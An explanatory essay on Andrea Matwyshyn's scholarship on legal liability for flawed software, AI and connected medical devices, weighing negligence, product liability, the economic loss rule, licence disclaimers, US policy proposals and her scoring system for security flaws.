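# Andrea Matwyshyn on legal liability for flawed software and AI

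## Why software makers seldom pay for defects

Andrea Matwyshyn is an American legal scholar and a professor in the law and engineering schools at Pennsylvania State University. She argues that companies that sell unsafe code should owe legal duties to the people it harms, and that courts and regulators should be able to enforce those duties. American law mostly does not impose such duties. Someone who loses data because of a programming mistake usually has no claim against the company responsible, or has a claim worth about the price of the software.

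According to her website, Matwyshyn practised as a corporate lawyer specialising in technology transactions before she became an academic, so she knows how software contracts are drafted. In 2014 she advised the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. She returned there in 2022–2023, when she also advised the enforcement office of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In 2015 she led the group that won a security research exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The exemption let researchers test consumer devices, medical device software and voting machines for flaws without fear of copyright penalties. This bears directly on liability because an injured user can hardly prove a defect that no outsider may lawfully look for.

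Matwyshyn develops her case in three main works. *Hidden Engines of Destruction* (2010) considers what a buyer may reasonably expect of the code in a digital product, and proposes duties to inspect it, warn of its hidden risks and repair it. *The Internet of Bodies* (2019) examines what happens to injury law and contract law when human bodies depend partly on connected technology to function. *Exploit Machina* (2026) proposes a new federal regulator, the Bureau of Technology Safety, to step in when broken technology and broken governance combine to harm the public irreparably. Her proposals rest mostly on fault and knowledge, and she does not argue that a software company should pay for every bug.

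### An architect loses her drawings

Suppose an architect pays $200 for a program that organises her drawings, and a faulty update from the maker deletes them overnight. She spends $3,000 on data recovery, misses a deadline and loses a $40,000 fee. The incident involves no hacking or physical injury.

Her lawyer would probably start with negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The architect would have to show that the maker owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. The carelessness may be easy to show a jury. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a flawed update that disabled computers on a huge scale and caused losses of about $10 billion. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that the company appears to have rushed the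 update out untested. He quotes two security experts, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier, on the precaution that would have contained the damage: release the change to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone.

Courts have held makers of physical goods to this standard for more than a century. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the facts of the best-known case, *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a car collapsed under its owner because one wheel had spokes made of defective wood. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer and did not know about the flaw. A reasonable inspection could have revealed it, but Buick had not inspected the wheel. The New York court held Buick liable, although the injured man had bought his car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick.

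The architect might also try product liability, the law that makes sellers and makers answer for injuries caused by defective products. American courts recognise three kinds of defect, and her lost drawings could illustrate any of them:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. The engineers wrote a sound update, but a corrupted copy went out to some customers.
- A design defect is a danger in the plan itself, which a reasonable alternative would have reduced. The update reorganised folders without first saving a backup.
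- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a foreseeable risk. The maker could have foreseen that the update would clash with a common type of disk and kept quiet.

Strict liability, which is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless, applies in full to manufacturing defects, so the maker pays even if its quality control was excellent. For design and warning defects, most courts ask whether the maker's choices were reasonable given the foreseeable risks, which is close to a negligence test. Software makers ship the same code to everyone, so when their products fail, the defect is usually in the design. Even if the law treated software as a product, courts would therefore usually still ask whether the maker's choices were reasonable. Scholars have argued for decades over whether negligence or product liability suits software better. DFRLab's *Design Questions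 in the Software Liability Debate*, a survey of 123 writings published between 1967 and 2023, found little sign of agreement.

Many courts would not let the architect's claim get that far, because they do not regard software as a product. Tennessee's statute defines a product as a "tangible object or goods produced", and Ohio's requires "tangible personal property". Berbari and Laws, two practising lawyers, write that courts routinely dismissed product liability claims over software on this ground. This has begun to change. In *Garcia*, a suit over an AI chatbot platform, a federal court in Florida allowed claims for negligence, failure to warn and product liability to proceed. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) stress the court's reasoning on duty, which rested on the plaintiff's allegation that the defendants knew of the risks and released the product anyway. But *Garcia* concerned a teenager's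 death, whereas the architect has lost only files and money.

Here the architect faces the economic loss rule, under which tort law generally gives no recovery for purely financial loss and leaves it to contract. Tort law covers civil wrongs outside contract, including negligence and product liability. Musser explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others, but no general duty to avoid accidentally causing them economic loss. The architect could therefore prove every careless step in the update's release and still lose, because the maker owed her no duty in tort to protect her fee.

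Her one decent reply is that tort law compensates for damage a defective product does to other property, and that the drawings were hers and separate from the program. Courts have not settled whether electronic files count as property for this purpose, and a court that treats them as intangible will classify their loss as financial. If the same mistake had stopped an insulin pump and injured a patient, the economic loss rule would not bar the claim.

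The rule has a serious justification, which is stronger for software because the financial harm from a defect can spread so widely. The disruption from CrowdStrike's update reached far beyond the company's own customers, and if everyone who lost money could sue, a single failure might bankrupt almost any developer. Musser favours more liability than the law now imposes, but he builds his own proposal around this danger of "crushing liability". The rule also assumes that people who deal with each other can agree in advance who will bear a loss, which justifies it only where they have a contract that actually settles the matter.

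### Warranties for toasters, "as is" for software

For physical goods, the law supplies part of the sales contract. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on the sale of goods that every state except Louisiana has adopted, adds certain promises to a sale. Under the implied warranty of merchantability, a merchant who sells a toaster promises, without having to say so, that it is fit for the ordinary purposes of a toaster. If the seller knows that the buyer has a particular purpose in mind and is relying on the seller's judgement, the seller also implicitly warrants that the goods will suit that purpose. Specific claims about the goods can create express warranties. A buyer who sues on any of these warranties must prove that the goods were not as warranted, but need not prove carelessness, and can often recover losses that resulted from the failure.

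Under the Code, sellers of goods may disclaim the implied warranties, and the words "as is" are normally enough. But the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 bars a company that gives a written warranty on a tangible consumer product from disclaiming the implied ones. Most appliance manufacturers want to advertise a written warranty, so the buyer of a toaster usually has some protection.

Software makers limit their liability through the end-user licence agreement (EULA), the standard-form contract a user must accept, often by clicking "I agree", to use a program. A typical EULA supplies the program "as is", disclaims the implied warranties, excludes liability for lost data and lost profits, and caps any remaining liability at the price paid. American courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), a construction company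 blamed faulty bidding software for a bid that came out $1.95 million too low. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld the licence terms, which limited the company's remedy to the fee it had paid for the software.

The architect can recover $200 at best because the economic loss rule confines her to her contract, which the maker wrote. One defence of this result is that cheap software is cheap partly because its makers do not insure their customers' businesses, and a customer with a lot at stake can keep backups or buy insurance. That defence would be more persuasive if buyers could judge the risk they were accepting. DFRLab describes the common view that they cannot, because they are poorly placed to evaluate the security of code, and that makers bear few costs when it is insecure. Matwyshyn's objections to EULAs go further, particularly for software that keeps someone alive.

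### The proposal of 2023 and what became of it

The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (March 2023) objected that software makers could use their market position to "fully disclaim liability by contract", which weakened their incentive to design securely or test before release. The administration promised to work with Congress on a law that would stop companies with market power from doing so and would set higher standards of care for software in high-risk uses. Companies that failed to take reasonable precautions would be liable. The administration acknowledged that even the best security programmes cannot prevent every vulnerability, and it wanted to spare volunteers and small developers whose open-source components end up in someone else's commercial product.

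They also proposed a safe harbor, which would shield a company from liability if it could show that it had followed a set of practices. They modeled it on a framework for secure development from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The idea was not new. In DFRLab's sample, 34 of the 123 writings endorsed secure development standards as part of a liability regime. With a safe harbor, companies learn what they must do far sooner than they would through years of court decisions, but it also limits what the law can require of them, and a checklist may miss the flaw that does the damage. Only 19 of the writings dealt with requirements on how makers handle or disclose vulnerabilities in their code, which is close to the main subject of Matwyshyn's 2010 article. DFRLab warns that the sample is not statistically representative.

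The architect would probably have gained nothing from the plan, since its liability section concerned insecure software. Musser finds the same limit in virtually all current proposals, which attach liability to vulnerabilities that a malicious outsider can exploit but leave out ordinary bugs that do the same harm without an attacker. He compares CrowdStrike with Linkos Group, a small Ukrainian company whose accounting software Russian-sponsored hackers slipped malicious code into during the NotPetya attack of 2017. Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped them, yet it would face potential liability under these proposals, while CrowdStrike would not. Musser adds that such a law would encourage developers to rush out buggy patches for low-risk vulnerabilities, and a hasty update is what erased the architect's drawings. He would cover bugs of every kind but, as in professional malpractice,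 let only people in a contractual or near-contractual relationship with the developer sue. This is a sensible fix, though bystanders would recover nothing for their financial losses.

The White House cybersecurity strategy promised liability legislation, but Congress passed none before Biden left office in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *White House Cybersecurity Strategy Stresses Software Safety* had predicted resistance from business and from Republicans in Congress. A month after Biden left, Dempsey (2025) wrote in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally be safe in assuming the idea was dead, but he tried to revive it on terms the new administration might accept. His best argument answers the objection that liability stifles innovation. Fifteen types of software weakness appeared in every edition of a standard list of the most dangerous ones from 2019 to 2023, although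 developers have techniques that eliminate some of the most common. In his view, companies that keep shipping these flaws are not innovating. He suggested that the government start with its own purchases and hold vendors liable for common weaknesses that an available technique would have removed.

The Trump administration dropped a Biden-era plan for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Its own strategy, published in March 2026 as *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), promises to "streamline cyber regulations to reduce compliance burdens, address liability" and align regulators better with industry. It does not specify whose liability it means or whether that liability should increase or decrease. The context suggests a decrease, since lighter regulation was the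 main cybersecurity request that business had made of the administration, according to Cybersecurity Dive. GovWin IQ's *Trump's Cyber Strategy Update*, written for government contractors, describes the strategy as nearly the opposite of Biden's plan to shift liability to vendors. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) lists no proposal on vendor liability among the strategy's six pillars. It mentions liability only in a question about what legal protection to give private companies that take on hostile hackers themselves.

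By late 2026, the 2023 proposal had no sponsor in the White House, and the remaining efforts were scattered. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord had led Secure by Design, a federal campaign that persuaded hundreds of companies to pledge to build safer products, though such a pledge gives an injured customer no grounds to sue. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* that they were continuing the work outside government.

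Bills in Congress take different approaches to liability. The U.S. Senate's *Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act* (2026), from Mark Warner and Ted Cruz, would have a working group write voluntary best practices for telephone and internet carriers and their suppliers, with independent assessors to certify the firms that adopt them. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects in EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* that the bill would limit both the liability of major technology firms and the power of states to take action against them, at a time when AI systems are uncovering vulnerabilities at an alarming pace. A bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expand liability, but for a narrower class of defendants. As Graham (2026) describes it in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers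 say*, the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. It would not help the architect, who would still have only her $200, because her drawings were lost without any hacking.

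## The duties to inspect, warn and repair

The architect would be in a better position under *Hidden Engines of Destruction*, because Matwyshyn does not make a maker's duties depend on whether a hacker was involved. She divides the harm code does to consumers into functionality harms and security harms, and the deleted drawings fit best as a functionality harm.

Functionality harms occur when people unexpectedly lose control or use of their own computers, either because the software's maker wrote the code badly or because it intended the effect. In one of Matwyshyn's examples, a doctor preparing for surgery notices that his X-ray images look degraded. He later reads that his operating system lowers image quality to make films harder to copy. In another, a woman plays a new music CD at work, and anti-copying code on the disc disables the sound editor she needs later that day.

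Security harms expose people to crime. Criminals may steal their data or add their computers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled remotely. One product can do both kinds of harm, and the CD in her example also lets intruders into the employer's network. Sony BMG sold discs much like it in 2005, with a licence that mentioned "a small proprietary software program" but not the security risks.

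In each case the maker is better placed than the user to learn of the danger in time to avoid it. Matwyshyn calls this an information imbalance, and she thinks the usual disclosures do little to correct it. Companies write EULAs to protect themselves. State laws require them to notify people whose data has leaked, but those notices arrive after the damage. The job-search site Monster.com knew that intruders were harvesting its users' data and waited five days before telling them, so anyone who uploaded a CV during that time had no warning.

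### Software as a shop

American law imposes duties to warn on manufacturers and on people who control land, and Matwyshyn regards digital products as a hybrid of goods and land. Like goods, they are used far from where they were made. But the maker of a toaster usually loses touch with it after the sale, whereas a software maker keeps sending updates and people keep returning to the same website. She adds that land and software both have visible and invisible parts, such as a field and the water beneath it, or a picture and the code that displays it. This comparison matters much less than the continuing connection, which lets the maker warn and repair after the sale.

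She therefore borrows the duties a shopkeeper owes customers in the shop. Customers may assume that someone has taken reasonable care to make the shop safe, and they need not watch for hidden defects. The shopkeeper must look for dangers, warn customers about them and fix them promptly.

These duties can cover harm done by other people, so they are useful against a software maker who blames the hacker. In *Bearman v. University of Notre Dame* (1983), a drunken football fan knocked someone down in the university's car park. The court held that the university owed its visitors protection because it knew people drank at games and became dangerous. In *Schropp v. Solzman* (1982), landowners let motorcyclists wear down earth banks on their property, and a mudslide then damaged the land next door. An Iowa court held the owners liable for failing to repair the damage the motorcyclists had done.

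Musser tests a similar analogy against *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), in which a landlord stopped employing a doorman despite knowing about a series of assaults in the building. The court held the landlord liable for an assault on a tenant. A developer resembles this landlord in some ways, since often only the developer can take precautions and customers have entrusted it with something valuable. But the court based the duty on the landlord's knowledge of crimes already occurring. Musser infers that such cases support a flexible inquiry into how a developer responded to a foreseeable threat but are a poor basis for detailed rules fixed in advance. Matwyshyn's focus on knowledge is consistent with *Kline*, though her numerical scoring system is harder to derive from the cases.

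The cases behind the analogy also mainly concern injured people and damaged land rather than purely financial loss, so a court could accept the comparison and still reject the architect's claim under the economic loss rule.

### What the maker must do

The reasonable expectation of code safety consists of three duties. Under the duty to inspect, before releasing code, a maker should be ready to attest that, to the best of its knowledge and after reasonable care, the code is safe for consumers. The maker does not have to promise that the code has no errors, but it must follow reasonable industry norms. Matwyshyn points out that many tools for finding obvious flaws are free, although some companies skip them to ship sooner. The maker should also check that it has not carried over known vulnerabilities from earlier versions.

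The duty to warn covers hidden risks that the maker knows or should know about. It applies both before and after the consumer first uses the product, because a safe program may later become unsafe. Matwyshyn compares a maker who stays silent to someone who invites visitors into a condemned building without mentioning the crumbling stairs.

The duty to repair requires companies to correct flaws promptly. Matwyshyn found no common legal or business standard for how quickly they should fix a vulnerability. She writes that American Express was slow to correct flaws in its website and ignored cardholders who asked about progress, including her. She also complains about patches that make matters worse, so rushing out a bad repair does not fulfill the duty she describes.

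Under all three duties, a maker is liable only if it is at fault. Matwyshyn would let each state choose the standard of knowledge within that limit. A maker should know about a vulnerability if the security community generally does. Experts cannot foresee every problem, so she asks whether the maker took all reasonable steps once it discovered the flaw or should have discovered it.

She limits the duties to those who receive something of value for their products. Open-source code supplied without payment is exempt, but a "free" program that tracks its users for advertisers is not, because the tracking data is a form of payment. She would also consider exempting companies with very few users. The payment rule is in some tension with other passages, where she insists that the duties should bind political campaigns, charities and public agencies, many of which charge their visitors nothing.

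Matwyshyn wants a legislature or the Federal Trade Commission to create these duties, and she calls waiting for the courts "a losing proposition". Judges would move slowly and disagree about how to prove that a particular data leak caused a particular loss and how to value that loss. She prefers state legislatures to Congress because states tend to act faster, and because a company that must satisfy California will often treat all its customers the same way. Federal law can displace state law claims, which is called preemption. Congress's 2003 law on spam email, for example, overrode most state spam laws and removed rights to sue that some of them had given.

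A statute could also set aside the economic loss rule, although she does not discuss it. She says little about remedies in general. A maker with repeated problems would face legal action "either from an agency or the public", but she does not say who could sue over which breach.

### Scoring a flaw

To apply these duties to security flaws, Matwyshyn has the maker score a vulnerability from 1 to 10 on five factors while it remains open, then average the scores. The table gives her scales and applies them to two invented cases. Illustration A is a shopping site that silently infects its visitors' computers. Illustration B is an accounting program with a flaw that would give an attacker complete control of a customer's computer, but it affects only the few customers who use an old feature.

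| Factor | A score of 1 means | A score of 10 means | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophistication of the attack | Low | Highly complicated | 8 | 2 |
| Severity of the harm | Low | Remote takeover of the computer | 9 | 10 |
| Triggering | The user must do a great deal | The user need do almost nothing | 9 | 6 |
| Urgency | Fix as soon as feasible | Fix immediately, before anything else | 10 | 4 |
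| Impact | A negligible number of consumers | All consumers | 6 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **8.4** | **4.6** |

An average below 3 puts the flaw in the lowest tier, which requires a safety notice. On a website, this might be a link in a yellow box at the top right of the page. The notice would show how many known data breaches had occurred in the past year, whether the company was patching a vulnerability, and how users could protect themselves.

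If the average is between 3 and 6, the maker must give the notice and stop sending advertisements and promotional emails, so that it does not draw new people into danger. Consumers who seek out the product can still get it. The accounting program falls in this range. If the average is above 6, the maker must withdraw the product until it has repaired the flaw. The shopping site would have to go offline and show a message asking visitors to return later. If the maker can confine the problem to one section of a site, the rest may stay up.

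Functionality harms are not scored. If a maker knows that its product causes or is likely to cause them, its only duty under the tiers is to provide a safety notice.

The formula gives a sensible answer for the shopping site, but averaging can hide a severe flaw that affects few people. The accounting program gets the maximum score for severity and still remains on sale. A flaw that scored 10 for severity and 1 on everything else would average 2.8, which requires only a notice. Yet when Matwyshyn describes the top tier, she says that a "critical, severe security issue" or an attack in progress calls for withdrawal. A legislature could remove the conflict by requiring withdrawal in either case, whatever the average.

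The first factor, sophistication, appears to be scored the wrong way round. Suppose two flaws each score 6 on the other four factors. If attacking the first takes great skill, it scores 10 for sophistication and averages 6.8, so the product must be withdrawn. If someone with little skill could attack the second, it scores 1 and averages 5, so the product stays. Most people would worry more about the second flaw, because far more attackers could use it. Perhaps she had in mind that a complicated attack may be a sign of organised criminals, but the urgency factor already covers attacks in progress.

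Matwyshyn describes urgency in two different ways. In her main text, it is the extent to which attackers are already using the flaw or can obtain a ready-made way to do so. On her scoring scale, it is how quickly the maker needs to fix the flaw. The second version is circular, because a company is supposed to use the score to decide how to respond, but it must judge how urgently to respond before it can calculate the score.

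Matwyshyn does not publish a full set of scores for any real incident, and her treatment of the job-site breach suggests that the tiers would be hard to apply. In the text she places the breach in the top tier because the attack was sophisticated and urgent and affected a large share of users. In footnote 162 she suggests that the Monster.com breach, on which she based the example, might belong in the middle tier. This may not be a direct contradiction, because the example also draws on another incident. But she leaves the scoring to the company, and if she can place much the same breach in either tier, a company with sales at stake will choose the tier that suits it.

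The safety notices may not work as well as she hopes either. Matwyshyn expects practically every website to carry one permanently, because companies are always patching something. She also warns that people who receive too many breach notices suffer from "notification fatigue". A yellow box on almost every website could have the same effect, even if a uniform design made it easier to find.

### Warnings and free speech

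Matwyshyn expected the main legal challenge to come from the First Amendment, since her rules would make some companies publish warnings and others take down their websites. She replied that the rules target code rather than the message. She compared data to speech and code to the truck with a bullhorn that delivers it.

Her main precedent is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. The Court held that when conduct combines speech and non-speech elements, the government may regulate the non-speech element if four conditions are met: the government has the constitutional power to act, the rule furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the rule restricts speech no more than is essential to serve it.

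Most of her argument concerns the second and third conditions. She argues that identity theft and botnets threaten systems the public depends on, including Social Security. She cites an estimate that data breaches had already compromised as many as one in seven adult Social Security numbers. To show that the rules are unrelated to expression, she uses a test from the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who asked whether it would matter if the audience understood English. It would not, because a malicious page infects visitors' computers whatever language they speak. To support compulsory warnings, she points to the labels the law already requires on food, alcohol and tobacco.

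The fault requirement also has a constitutional purpose. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the Supreme Court let states hold publishers liable for defaming private individuals only if the publishers were at fault. Matwyshyn applies the same rule to code, because strict liability would deter people from speaking online.

This defence is more convincing for warnings than for withdrawal. Matwyshyn concedes that attackers are more likely to target unpopular speakers and that compliance may cost such speakers proportionally more. She advises these speakers to choose secure hosting companies and negotiate careful contracts. But under the top tier, a campaign's enemies could create a legal duty to take down its website by attacking it successfully, perhaps in the week before an election. Taking the site down would protect visitors, but it would also let the attackers silence the campaign.

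### How buggy is too buggy?

To comply with the duty to inspect, a maker has to know how much inspection is enough. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* asks a version of this question about liability as a whole, "How buggy is too buggy?", which Schneier quotes in *On Software Liabilities* while welcoming Dempsey's proposal. In *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Dempsey argues that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification each raise the same problem.

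Dempsey does not think the word "reasonable" solves the problem. A jury may report only that a product was unreasonably dangerous and that the defendant must pay a certain sum, so the next developer learns very little from the verdict. Case-by-case decisions on car safety took decades, and he does not believe cybersecurity can wait that long. He would rather have technical rules like those for other products, such as the requirement that a lawnmower's blade stop within three seconds.

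His proposal has three parts. The first is a floor of known mistakes, such as shipping a product with a default password, for which liability would be almost automatic. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal civilian cyber agency, would choose these mistakes from a public catalogue that listed 934 types of software weakness when he spoke. Second, courts would apply the design-defect test from product liability to other flaws. Third, a safe harbor would protect developers who followed sound development practices from liability for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor.

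Dempsey complains that existing security frameworks let developers define their own risks, so a developer that "lowballs" the risk can lowball the precautions too. The same complaint applies to Matwyshyn's formula. A list of known mistakes to avoid would set a minimum for her duty to inspect that companies could not argue down. Her duties to warn and repair would cover flaws discovered after release, when a list of design rules is less helpful.

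Musser is sceptical of such lists. A practice that looks inexcusable may be reasonable in a product that attackers have little chance of exploiting, and removing it costs money that could buy more security elsewhere. Dempsey partly answers this objection by imposing liability only when someone exploits a flaw and causes actual damage, a limit that also excludes the architect. He wants to discourage people from searching for harmless flaws to sue over.

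### Bugs without hackers

Musser argues against limiting the duties to security flaws, first because it is hard to tell which flaws count as security flaws. Researchers have shown that a few pieces of tape can make a vision system read a stop sign as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. If a self-driving car crashes for this reason, its software has failed in a situation that the developer did not anticipate, but it is unclear whether the person who applied the tape has "hacked" anything. Musser thinks compensation should not depend on whether the tape counts as a hack.

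Musser also finds the limit hard to reconcile with the rest of tort law, which usually holds people liable for their own actions more readily than for a criminal's. When the court in *Kline* required the landlord to guard against attackers, it could assume that landlords were already liable for injuries they carelessly caused themselves. Software makers generally have no such liability for economic loss. He compares a security-only law to one that makes car manufacturers pay pedestrians hit by reckless drivers but not drivers hurt when the car malfunctions.

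Matwyshyn answers much of this by including functionality harms. Her definition covers people who lose the use of their computers because of badly written code, whether or not a criminal is involved. CrowdStrike would have had to take reasonable care in checking its 2024 update before releasing it, and the architect's software maker would have owed the same care.

Her answer is weaker once the product is released, because only security flaws can trigger a halt to outreach or a withdrawal. If a maker learns that an update is wiping customers' files, the tiers require a notice. If it learns that a hacker could use the same update to wipe the files, the tiers may require it to withdraw the product. The duty to repair applies in both cases, but the tiers restore the distinction that Musser criticises when speed matters most. Scoring functionality harms on the same scale would largely solve the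 problem, although someone would have to replace the questions about attackers.

Her approach has a similarly mixed effect on the harmful patches that Musser expects a security-only law to encourage. He describes a vulnerability in some Intel processors that the company could fix only with a patch that slowed them by up to 50 percent. Customers sued, and the court dismissed their negligence claims under the economic loss rule. Matwyshyn would at least require a warning about the slowdown, so that customers could weigh it against the risk of attack. But a maker that has had to withdraw its product earns nothing from new sales until it finishes the repair, so it is under heavy pressure to rush. Her duty to inspect discourages rushing, but a maker that ignores this duty faces less immediate consequences.

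Functionality harms make Musser's concern about the number of people who could sue more pressing, because ordinary bugs are more numerous than exploitable ones and a single bug exists in every copy of a program. Matwyshyn would exempt some makers, but she sets no general limit on claimants. Musser draws the reasoning for his near-contractual limit from malpractice law. A lawyer's client can usually sue over a purely financial loss because the lawyer promises careful work, cannot promise a result, and knows far more than the client about whether the work was careful. Musser admits that the comparison is imperfect, since software developers need no licence and malpractice liability normally falls on individuals, whereas most developers are employees of large companies.

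His reason for protecting the client is very close to Matwyshyn's argument about information imbalance. A legislature could combine her three duties with his limit on who may recover financial losses. The architect could then sue the maker because she bought the program from it, but a builder who lost work because her drawings were late could not.

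## Bodily injury and the limits of contract disclaimers

The architect's claim is difficult mainly because she lost only files and money. In *The Internet of Bodies*, Matwyshyn predicts that courts will be more receptive once flawed code starts to injure people. Judges have often rejected claims over leaked private data because the plaintiffs could not show an actual financial loss. A patient hurt by an implant has hospital bills and lost wages, and courts routinely award damages for bodily injury. The economic loss rule does not bar the patient's claim either. *Garcia*, the chatbot case, fits Matwyshyn's prediction because it concerned a death and the court let the product liability claim proceed, but one early ruling is weak evidence.

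In 2016, a software fault that would have been a nuisance in an office put a patient at risk. A monitoring computer went black during a heart procedure because anti-malware software had begun its hourly scan. The patient lay sedated for about five minutes while staff restarted the program. The patient survived, and the manufacturer blamed the hospital for setting up the equipment incorrectly.

Matwyshyn uses the term "Internet of Bodies" for human bodies that depend partly on the Internet and related technology, including AI, to function. She divides the devices that connect these bodies into three generations. Body-external devices, such as fitness trackers, stay outside the body. Body-internal devices, such as pacemakers with digital components, sit at least partly inside it. Body-melded devices would send information in both directions between the brain and outside computers. Her example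 is an implant to improve a healthy person's thinking, which developers were still far from producing in 2019.

She expects these devices to suffer from what she calls Builder Bias, in which manufacturers ship a product before securing it because they fear that security work will delay the launch. Some medical devices, for example, had passwords written permanently into their code. Security researchers knew by 2012 that an attacker could take control of a pacemaker remotely. One manufacturer nevertheless responded to a report of flaws in its pacemakers by denying the problem and suing. In August 2017 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told patients with the affected pacemakers to see their doctors for an update. It was the agency's first recall of a device solely over information security. If an attacker had hurt a patient in the meantime, the earlier report would have helped prove that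 the manufacturer knew of the danger.

### What the pacemaker cases offer

Matwyshyn looks to lawsuits over pacemakers and cochlear implants for signs of how courts will treat newer devices. Pacemaker patients have sued for negligence, design defects, failure to warn, breach of warranty, fraud, misrepresentation, unfair trade practices and racketeering. She reports that some claims for failure to warn and breach of warranty succeeded. But the two rulings she cites decided only that federal law did not block the claims, so the plaintiffs still had to prove them. One of the rulings concerned a product for back surgery.

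Preemption is a major obstacle. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 stop states from adding certain safety requirements to the federal ones, and manufacturers argue that a court judgment against them amounts to such a requirement. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a woman needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed, apparently because of a faulty wire. The FDA had cleared the wire through the shortened 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, largely because the FDA had checked the wire for equivalence and had not ruled on whether its design was safe.

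The Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, a far more thorough review of safety and effectiveness. The Court held that this approval preempts state claims over a device's safety unless they rest on a breach of federal requirements. Matwyshyn relies on *Lohr* in her discussion of tort law and leaves out *Riegel*, so she makes the law look more open to lawsuits over devices with premarket approval than it is. She also suggests that manufacturers may face more lawsuits if the FDA puts their device in a lower risk class. The type of review is a better guide than the class, because the wire in *Lohr* belonged to the highest-risk class and its maker still had to defend the case.

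Some lawsuits over implants survived *Riegel*. Six months later, in *Purcel v. Advanced Bionics*, a federal court in Texas let warranty and strict liability claims over a cochlear implant continue. But a patient whose fully approved pacemaker has a coding flaw would generally need to show that the manufacturer broke a federal rule. Since 2023, federal law has required manufacturers seeking approval for connected devices to plan for finding and patching security flaws, so ignoring a known flaw might count as a violation.

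This produces an odd result for some of the products that worry her. The maker of a fully approved pacemaker gets the strongest protection from lawsuits. If the FDA decided that a recreational eye implant was not a medical device, its maker would get no protection from the 1976 law, but the agency would not have reviewed the implant before it went on sale. Users would have more freedom to sue over injuries, but injuries would also be more likely.

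Manufacturers have another defence for products that nobody can make completely safe. Under comment k to Section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law, such a product is not defective if its maker prepared it properly and gave suitable warnings. Courts have applied this rule to pacemakers, though Matwyshyn notes that it does not always defeat a claim. The defence makes sense for the unavoidable risks of putting hardware in a heart, but it is much harder to apply to a permanent password, which engineers know how to leave out.

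A case about a faulty wire gives courts little guidance on how to judge code. Matwyshyn expects years of uncertainty and results that depend heavily on the facts, which she does not think is necessarily bad. She rejects a rule that would limit liability merely because a product contains software, but warns that the opposite rule, in an "unnuanced form", might damage medical innovation. She was less patient with the courts in 2010. Her greater patience now is partly justified because judges know how to value bodily injury.

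### Safer crashes instead of perfect code

In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) proposes a test that falls between immunity and liability for every bug. He argues that some software crashes are statistically inevitable, so making companies pay for failing to prevent them would delay products such as self-driving cars and connected medical devices without improving their software. Courts faced a similar problem with road accidents in the late 1960s and began to hold carmakers responsible for unsafe designs that injured people during a crash. Choi would ask whether a manufacturer had built in enough fault tolerance, a system's ability to cope safely when part of it fails.

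A court considering the monitor that went black might ask whether a backup display should have taken over, without having to decide whether the programmers could have foreseen every clash with anti-malware software. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed or severely injured several patients in the 1980s, is a clearer example. Its designers relied on software for safety checks that separate hardware had performed on an earlier model, so when the software failed, nothing else stopped the overdose.

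Choi's test overlaps with what Matwyshyn calls the Magic Gadget problem, in which people trust a device so much that they don't plan for its failure. His question is also narrower than whether a whole program was reasonable, which should make it easier for a court to answer. But the test is better suited to accidents than to attacks. An intruder who takes over an insulin pump might give it commands that its software would accept from a doctor. A fixed limit on the dose could contain the damage, but the manufacturer should also have to explain how the intruder got in. Matwyshyn addresses the break-in by insisting that manufacturers secure devices before they ship them.

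### Agreeing to the terms of an implant

Disclaimers are already at their weakest when someone suffers a physical injury. American courts generally do not let the seller of a new product use one to defeat a product liability claim for bodily harm. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is also presumed to be unconscionable, or too unfair to enforce. Matwyshyn's criticism of EULAs therefore matters most where those protections do not apply, such as when a court decides that software is neither a product nor goods, or when a company switches off a working device.

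Matwyshyn (2018), in *The ‘Internet of Bodies’ Is Here. Are Courts and Regulators Ready?*, imagines a prosthetic arm with software that turns brain signals into movement. Under the end-user licence agreement, the user only licenses the arm and its software. The manufacturer then revises its privacy policy, and the user rejects the new version. Matwyshyn asks whether the company may disable the arm remotely, or even require the user to have surgery to remove it. Some companies have already threatened to deactivate household devices in similar disputes. She thinks some courts might enforce the contract strictly, while others would hesitate because the user could be physically harmed.

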